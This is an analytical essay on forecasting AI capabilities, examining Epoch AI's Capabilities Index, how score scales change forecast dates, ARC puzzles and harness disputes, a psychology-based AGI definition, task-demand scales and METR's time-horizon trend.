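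In practice this matters less for the index than for a single benchmark. A model near the ceiling of one test is often in the middle of another, and the second test then mostly determines its place on the index. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. To show this, he replaced every model's ECI with its rank and found that the two correlated at about 0.97. Ranks would still be a terrible measure of speed, because a company that released one greatly improved model would raise the top rank by 1, while a company that reached the same level through 100 small updates would raise it by 100.

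Lewis's more serious objection is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. There is no obvious reason why tests of chess, science and programming should share one shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, Epoch could stretch any part of the capability scale, bend each curve to compensate, and get the same predicted scores. The data would then establish only the order of the models.

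Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI scale is linear, and that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This depends on the shared curve being about right. Epoch also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

### The evidence for the index

Epoch's first reason for combining benchmarks is that each one covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Two strong recent models would both get nearly perfect scores on an old common-sense test. An index that combines easy and hard tests can track progress for much longer.

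Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on their index, even though their method uses no information about dates. When they repeated the fit 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, 95% of the estimated rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The index also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did.

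Ho and colleagues then tested a forecast using only the data available in September 2024. A straight line through that data slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. They chose the date as close to a worst case, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were just appearing. A small error in those conditions is encouraging, but this is one forecast over about a year, and it predicted later values of the index rather than any event outside it.

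This test suggests a limit to the y-axis objection. A forecast of when the index will reach a certain value only requires the line to stay straight on this scale, which later data can check. The index's units don't have to be true units of ability. The objection applies fully to claims that AI itself is improving faster or slower, or that a certain number of points is the distance left to the automation of research.

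Putting every model on one line also hides differences in what each model does well. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than it predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Studies disagree about how many separate abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement partly to researchers testing different generations of AI systems.

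The current trend looks steady. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning step. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval spans about five and a half months of progress at the current rate and includes the previous record of 161.7, set by GPT-5.5 Pro.

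### Benchmarks that change along with the models

A test that every model fails or every model passes is little use for comparing them, so designers choose tasks that distinguish among current models and those expected soon. Epoch also prefers benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Benchmarks therefore change along with the models they measure, and a change in the trend may come from either.

Suppose AI progress is slowing down while designers release tests that each cover a narrower range of ability. Models' scores on these tests could keep rising as fast as before. The ECI formula can in principle detect this, because it should give a narrower test a steeper slope. But it can distinguish steeper tests from faster progress only by assuming that scores on all tests follow the same type of curve.

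Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Lewis suggests that some of this apparent speed-up could come from a change in the mix of benchmarks. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. More tests of reasoning would tilt the index towards the new models' strengths.

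Epoch AI had earlier compared the index with three other measures. Progress on two of them, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, also sped up around 2024. The third, WeirdML, separates models less sharply and showed no acceleration. Lewis would expect this, but one benchmark is weak evidence. Epoch cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, and Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive. Another possibility is that reasoning has become more important for what people want AI to do, in which case its greater weight in the index is appropriate.

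Ho and colleagues' method can report a speed-up that isn't there. When they simulated scores for models that improved at a constant rate, it still found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. On the real scores, it found that improvement was 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold. Together with the time horizon and the mathematics benchmarks, this result makes a speed-up in 2024 likely for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, but its size is much less certain.

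The same caution applies to company versions of the index. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the benchmark trend it shows uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Judging whether that trend has doubled in speed still depends on the distances between scores, whoever calculates them.

### One set of scores, three dates

A forecast date can depend heavily on the scale used for scores. For example, suppose the best AI systems score 20%, 40% and 60% on a benchmark in years 0, 1 and 2, and a forecaster wants to know when they will reach 95%.

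On the raw percentages, the scores rise by 20 points a year, and the straight line reaches 95% at year 3.75. Another forecaster might prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. This is the scale on which the logistic curve becomes a straight line. The three scores are then −1.39, −0.41 and 0.41, and the target is 2.94. A line through the first and last scores rises by 0.90 a year, so it needs

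(2.94 + 1.39) / 0.90 ≈ 4.8 years

A third forecaster could measure how long the error rate takes to halve. It fell from 80% to 40% in two years. A score of 95% requires an error rate of 5%, which is four halvings from 80%, so at the same pace it would take eight years from the 80% starting point.

| Scale | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Progress appears to be | 95% reached in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
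| Percentage right | 20 | 20 | steady | year 3.75 |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.81 | slowing down | about year 4.8 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.42 | 0.58 | speeding up | year 8 |

All three scales put the systems in the same order, so each is a monotone rescaling of the others. Progress is speeding up on only one of them, yet that scale gives the latest date because it places 95% so far beyond 60%.

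Three results like these can't rule out any of the lines, though a longer series could. The line through the raw percentages fits the middle score, 40% in year 1, exactly, while the log-odds line gives 38% and the error-halving line gives about 43%. But on a test of 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 40% by about 5 points in either direction, which is more than either of those lines misses by.

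If only the order of the scores is known, a straight-line forecast could put 95% at any date after year 2. A forecaster could invent a scale that places 20%, 40% and 60% at 0, 1 and 2, and 95% at 50. This scale keeps the scores in order and puts the first three on a straight line that reaches 95% in year 50. The scale is arbitrary, but nothing in the three scores rules it out. The case for a more sensible scale has to come from other evidence, such as how scores on older benchmarks approached their ceilings.

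### Crossings that have already happened

The question of when a system first scored at least 50% has a more stable answer. The best system in year 1 scored 40% and the best in year 2 scored 60%, so the first test result above the line came in year 2. This is true on all three scales in the table and on every other monotone rescaling. If *f* is any function that keeps scores in order, then

s ≥ 50% exactly when f(s) ≥ f(50%)

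The same results therefore pass on both scales, and the first pass has the same date. This makes a crossing attractive as a public threshold, because people can agree on it without agreeing on a unit.

Drawing a line between the two test results gives a more exact date for the crossing, but that date depends slightly on the scale. It is year 1.5 on the raw percentages and about year 1.45 on the error-halving scale. No rescaling can move it outside the gap between the two tests. A crossing that is still to come has a test only before it, so no later test limits how far rescaling can move its date.

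Delays between systems don't depend on the scale either. If the leader reaches 60% in year 2 and a cheaper system reaches it in year 3, the cheaper system is one year behind at that level on any scale, because the delay is measured in time, not ability. A forecaster can learn something about the pace of AI from such delays without knowing how much better a system at 60% is than one at 40%.

This stability covers only changes of unit. The date of a crossing can still move because of mistakes in the test, a different harness, or an index whose values change when its makers add data. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, scored 148.75 in an earlier edition of the ECI and 147.51 in a later one. If 148 had been an agreed threshold, the later edition would have moved the crossing to August, when GPT-5 was released. The order of some models also changed. Grok 4 was slightly ahead of o3 in the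 earlier edition and slightly behind it in the later one, though the difference was well within the margin of error both times. Anyone who wants a crossing to keep its date should settle on the test, harness and scoring rule in advance, or use a single edition of the index throughout.

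## Benchmarks designed from a theory of intelligence

Epoch AI builds its index from available benchmarks without defining intelligence. If a benchmark is only as informative as the theory behind it, tests based on an explicit theory should support better predictions. Three projects can help test this: the ARC puzzles, a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based partly on human psychology, and a method that rates tasks by the abilities they require.

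### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Someone who plays chess well had to learn it, so they can probably learn other difficult things too. A chess program may beat every human and still be unable to learn anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to four things:

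- *Scope* is the range of tasks that count. Chollet uses tasks that people can learn.
- *Priors* are what a system knows before it starts on a task.
- *Experience* is the practice it gets.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the practice falls short of preparing a system for the test. It is zero if the simplest program that handles the practice situations also handles the test.

By Chollet's definition, if two systems reach the same skill after the same practice, the one that knew less at the start is more intelligent. He also distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games would be the intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game would be the skill program, however well it plays.

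Nobody can fully list what a person or a machine already knows, so Chollet limited his test to knowledge nearly everyone has. He took this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry.

The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule may be to complete a symmetrical pattern or pick out the most common shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. The puzzles contain no words or everyday objects, which limits the priors needed to solve them, and the small number of examples limits the test-taker's experience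 with each rule. Every puzzle is also different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare their systems for them.

Chollet's definition specifies what to measure but not how a system comes to learn efficiently. He calls the strategies by which the brain turns experience into knowledge "part of the black box that we seek to characterize". Core Knowledge is closer to a causal theory, because Chollet holds that inborn assumptions explain why people learn some skills so quickly. But it concerns people, and he used it to choose what the puzzles contain, not to predict how AI would improve. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning.

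The original ARC score was the share of puzzles solved, so it didn't measure efficiency. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Chollet thought that a system that solved ARC as well as people do would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. His evidence was that people who do well on similar tests tend to do well at other mental work. He called the claim "highly speculative" and compared it to the hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to much broader abilities. He also noted that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test.

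### From puzzles to games

In 2019, no machine learning technique seemed able to make progress on ARC. Chollet suggested that a program might solve it by searching for other programs, written in a special language with Core Knowledge built in. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used roughly this kind of search and solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Similar methods dominated for another three years. In 2024, the best competition score rose to 53.5% through test-time training, in which a model continues training on a puzzle's examples during the test. Outside the competition, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that language models could solve unfamiliar puzzles if they first reasoned at length.

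This history is the best evidence that the theory helped. Before o1, language models kept improving on other benchmarks as developers added data and computing power, but made little progress on ARC. The foundation reports that in March 2026 even the latest models did poorly on the original puzzles when they answered without reasoning first. A forecaster would have expected this by accepting Chollet's distinction between stored skill and learning, but not by extrapolating from the other benchmarks.

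*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and claims "predictive power" for the original benchmark because it detected the arrival of reasoning in AI. But the benchmark detected this only when it happened. The theory didn't imply that it would happen in late 2024 rather than 2022 or 2030, and the change didn't come by the route Chollet had sketched.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as the original's but take people about 300 seconds to solve instead of 30. A team from NVIDIA won that year's competition with 24%, using a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles. The leading commercial models also improved, and the foundation came to suspect that they too had trained on similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, and developers can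 repeat this millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the number code that ARC assigns to colours, although its instructions neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC.

Chollet's 2019 paper warned against tasks that developers can generate at will, because developers can get a high score by training a system on many of them. The theory correctly identified how ARC scores could become misleading, but it didn't give the designers a way to prevent it.

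ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must discover both the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score depends on the number of actions, which brings it closer to the 2019 definition. For each level that an AI completes, it is

(actions a typical successful human needed / actions the AI needed)²

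with a cap for levels on which the AI does much better than the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%. The designers squared the ratio to penalise wasteful play more heavily, and without the squaring the same AI would get 50%, so the distances between scores partly reflect that choice.

In the preview of ARC-AGI-3, a program could rank highly through blind search, without the ability that ARC was supposed to measure. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an entry that kept a map of the game states it had reached and systematically tried new actions, without learning anything. The program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents based on the leading language models.

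At least two of ten human testers had completed each game in the final benchmark. At launch, the highest-scoring AI system was Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and a test version of Grok 4.20 at 0.10%.

### One model, two harnesses

About six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

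The dispute behind these two numbers began before Astra. ARC Prize had decided against using specialised harnesses for its official results because a designer can write a strategy for the games into the software. In a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a handmade one. In another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses can solve particular games without any progress towards general ability.

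*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, argued that the official harness distorted the results. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. With settings that kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

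The foundation's argument against handmade strategies doesn't apply to these settings, which have nothing to do with any particular game. ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses within each setting:

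| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score and treats the benchmark as saturated. Many outlets compared that score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and admits that TNW made the same mistaken comparison. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

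Comparing models from different companies, or drawing a trend, requires a fixed harness. For judging what Astra can do at work, the settings that OpenAI's customers use are more relevant. Chollet defines the intelligence of a "system" without settling whether the system includes the software that stores a model's reasoning, so his definition doesn't favor either choice. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which is an argument for the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

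Astra's results also refuted ARC Prize's pre-launch prediction that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even in games they eventually solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

This doesn't make Astra more intelligent than people under the 2019 definition, which accounts for all the knowledge and practice a system brings to a task. A count of actions leaves out everything Astra learned in training, including any practice on similar games. The comparison also depends on whether one counts actions or money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

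ARC Prize called Astra a step change but not AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

A test that covers many abilities might avoid the narrowness of a single kind of puzzle or game. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many mental tests and finding which results rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities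 such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 percentage points. Evaluators set tasks adapted from human tests and add the results up to an AGI Score:

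| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

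A third of the improvement came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 scored nothing. Neither model could store new long-term memories.

GPT-5's total score was 30 points higher than GPT-4's about two years earlier, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% around 2028. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so applying the same method to each domain separately gives no date. CHC theory doesn't help to choose between these forecasts, because it describes human abilities, not how soon a machine might gain the ones it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They also define "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research without people, as something separate that might arrive before or after AGI, so even a correct date for a score of 100% wouldn't be a date for the automation of AI research.

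The way Hendrycks and colleagues combine the domains is also questionable. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits the whole. If that is right, they shouldn't add up points, because a strength in one domain can then make up for a weakness in another. The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the framework treats intelligence as a flat checklist, and doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

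One clear advantage of borrowing the structure from psychology is that, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the ten domains are fixed in advance, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing how a system performs.

However, the structure CHC describes in people may not hold in AI systems. Its broad abilities are groups of tests on which people's scores correlate, so they depend on how people differ from one another, and AI systems may differ from one another in other ways. Even in people, the theory doesn't establish what causes these correlations, and psychologists still disagree about whether a single underlying capacity is responsible.

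*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests for the corresponding structure in AI, using the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results on five of these benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. Part of that 90% reflects newer models beating older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%.

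He also removed the general factor and examined what was left. Competition mathematics then grouped with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic grouped with programming. CHC-style scoring puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain, but they fell into separate groups in these models' results, as one would expect if the human categories didn't fit the models.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Krakauer emphasizes that most of the remaining correlations were negative. But his general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's remaining strengths and weaknesses must add up to about zero. With five tests of similar variability, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/(5−1), or −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The only informative part is which tests pair up, and 19 models are too few to be confident about that. The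 correlation between competition mathematics and science also dropped from 0.92 to 0.13 between one period and the next.

The "fall" in the title is a drop in the general factor's share of the variation on four benchmarks, from 92% to 64%, but the latest period included only four models. When Krakauer kept the older models in the sample and added newer ones in order of release, the factor's share stayed above 90%. His results give no reason to assume that AI abilities have the same structure as human ones, though they don't establish that the structure is different.

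Hendrycks and colleagues make one causal claim. They expect the lack of long-term memory to hold AI back on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context, even though a large context window can hide the problem on shorter tasks. In the ARC results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both did much better when the harness preserved their earlier reasoning. Memory clearly mattered, but ordinary software supplied it without any change to the models. If similar software also works for jobs that take weeks, a model's score of zero for memory storage will poorly predict what people can do with the model.

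### Rating tasks by what they demand

Researchers can also apply a theory of abilities to the tasks before looking at any system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents this method, which the ADELE technical blog also describes. The method uses 18 written scales for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model reads each task and rates how much of each ability the task requires. In *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o rates tasks from 0 to 5 on 16 of these scales. A question about the boiling point of water might get 1 for natural science and 0 for reasoning, while a difficult proof might get 5 for logical reasoning.

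Once a system has attempted many rated tasks, evaluators can identify the level of each demand at which it starts to fail. These levels form its ability profile. Evaluators can then train a model, called an assessor, to predict from a task's ratings whether the system will solve it. Suppose a system handles quantitative reasoning up to level 4 but spatial reasoning only up to level 2. It will probably fail a geometry problem that demands level 3 of both, even though its average level is also 3.

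This partly solves the problem Lizka raises, that a benchmark's units depend on which tasks its designer happened to include. If a designer adds a hundred easy questions, a system's average score goes up, but the level at which it starts to fail stays roughly the same.

According to *Scales++*, the method can predict how a system will perform on new tasks. A single benchmark score can't do this on its own, because it implies the same chance of success on every task. But accurate predictions wouldn't be enough to show that the scales describe real abilities, since a program might predict success fairly well from a task's length and wording, without any theory. The predictions support the theory only if they are more accurate than such a program's. Tasks from a new source are the best test of this, because superficial patterns are less likely to carry over to them.

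The scales also explain failures in a limited sense, by describing how changes to a task affect a system's chance of failing. The system in the example becomes more likely to fail when a task demands more spatial reasoning. A causal model of intelligence would also cover changes to the system, including which part limits its spatial reasoning and what more training would do.

For the same reason, the method can't predict much about future systems by itself. An assessor needs an ability profile, and a system that nobody has built doesn't have one. A forecaster would first have to extrapolate from the profiles of existing systems. *General Scales* includes curves of how abilities change with scale, which might help, but the forecast would still depend on ordinary trend extrapolation.

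### What the theories helped to predict

Theory has been most useful for predicting which tasks a given kind of system will fail. The demand ratings and Chollet's distinction between skill and learning can both be used for this, at least in principle, without an explanation of what causes intelligence.

Chollet's wider inference from puzzles to useful work fared worse. He had expected a human-level ARC solver to have about as wide a range of abilities as a human. In March 2026, after large gains on the puzzles, *ARC-AGI-3* still described reasoning models as able to automate work only in fields where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Chollet's defenders can fairly say that he didn't mean models that had practised on similar puzzles, but then a forecaster couldn't tell from the score alone which kind of solver had arrived.

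There is little evidence that theory helped predict later scores. ARC's designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's 2026 report on the 2025 competition). A new version is therefore likely to start with very low scores even if AI is close to solving it. ARC-AGI-3's launch scores did not indicate that a model would reach 62.7% about six months later. Ho and colleagues used no theory of intelligence, yet the straight line they drew through their index only slightly underestimated the following year's best models. The comparison is a little unfair, since an index of many benchmarks naturally moves more smoothly than a single test. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a forecast can only be as good as the theory behind the benchmark.

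None of the three projects yields a date for a target event, and more precise measurements wouldn't change that. Researchers can use a definition of intelligence to identify what AI still lacks, but not to predict how quickly developers will supply it. The score for long-term memory storage was zero in both 2023 and 2025, and when that changes depends on how much labour, money and computing power developers put into the problem and how hard it turns out to be.

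## Extrapolating without a theory: METR's time horizon

Many forecasters predict dates from METR's time horizon, which doesn't rest on any theory of intelligence. METR timed people on a set of tasks, tested which of those tasks AI models could do, and drew a line through the results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that, according to a Google DeepMind engineer, many people first encountered the idea that AI will matter a great deal through this graph. If forecasts need a theory of intelligence, the ones based on the time horizon should have visible problems.

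### From stopwatch to success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script (a list of commands for a computer) from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests financial trades to run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

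To get these times, METR had skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas the arithmetic mean would be two and a half. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained on AXRP that some people take much longer than others and would otherwise dominate the result. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and relied on its researchers' estimates.

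METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long tasks take, though these made up almost half of all attempts on the tasks longer than about a minute. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR defends the choice by saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

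Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the curve gives 50%. The formula closely resembles item response theory, except that it uses human working time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the models' answers.

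For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. It has a 65% chance of completing a six-hour task, 35% for a 24-hour task and 23% for a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. If success had a half-life, a model would face the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, perhaps because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty.

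### The doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all the leading models and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

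METR is more confident in this slope than in any single model's horizon. If the test contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratios between the horizons barely change.

METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. The doubling time over the whole period changed little, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* describes the recent trend as growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. An 89-day doubling time would mean 17-fold growth, so people looking at the same chart disagree about the current rate. The post also forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. That forecast comes from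 reasoning about inputs, because the trend alone doesn't show when growth will slow.

The most recent horizons are very uncertain. METR estimates a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours, because METR considers measurements above that unreliable on its current tasks.

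### A working month, a week or a year

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length and counts the doublings that remain:

days remaining = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer (log₂(167/12)). At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon after 338 days, in January 2027. At 207 days per doubling, it would take 786 days, until about April 2028.

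Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees typically start to earn their keep after about that long. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month to work could write large applications, start companies and make scientific discoveries. Ngo had general ability in mind, though, and METR's tasks cover only software and research. Another forecaster could reasonably prefer a different length. Scholl notes that METR itself suggested that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to automate much of AI research. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year. Starting again from 12 hours, these targets give very different dates:

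| Target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 155 days, mid-2026 | 360 days, early 2027 |
| Month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 338 days, early 2027 | 786 days, spring 2028 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 657 days, late 2027 | 1,528 days, spring 2030 |

The forecast also depends on the success rate required. Requiring 80% instead of 50% makes the starting horizon four to six times shorter, which delays the predicted date by 6 to 8 months at the faster rate and 14 to 18 months at the slower one.

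Uncertainty about the starting point also changes the predicted date. At the faster rate, a one-month horizon was four months away if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, but almost 15 months away if it was 5.3 hours. Starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model reduces this problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* does this and gets a range of dates by refitting the line to 10,000 random selections of the models. It warns that this range leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

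Kwa and colleagues extrapolate that AI will reach a one-month time horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (their introduction extends it to mid-2031). Using only 2024 and 2025 models would have moved half the probability to 2027 or even late 2026. They say most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real ones, neither of which the interval accounts for.

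The line can't stay straight all the way to an AI that does everything people can do. Such an AI would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. If this kind of AI is possible, growth must speed up before it arrives. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, pointed out that there is little data on how much it will speed up. He added that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the parameter that controls this can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

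### What METR's checks can show

A steady trend on one set of tasks might be peculiar to that set. Kwa and colleagues ran several checks that are relevant to different parts of the forecast.

METR first tested whether the trend depended on the 66 shortest tasks, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds. It had created these to measure old models such as GPT-2, which fail at nearly everything longer. Without them, and using only models from 2023 to 2025, the trend still agreed with the one since 2019, so the shortest tasks are unlikely to have produced it. But the remaining tasks were all in software and research, so the check doesn't show whether other kinds of work follow the same trend.

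Kwa and colleagues next addressed the worry that test tasks are too tidy. They rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the task is novel and whether the environment changes while the AI works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. However, their success improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If this holds for real work, messiness makes a forecast too early by a fixed amount but doesn't change the doubling time.

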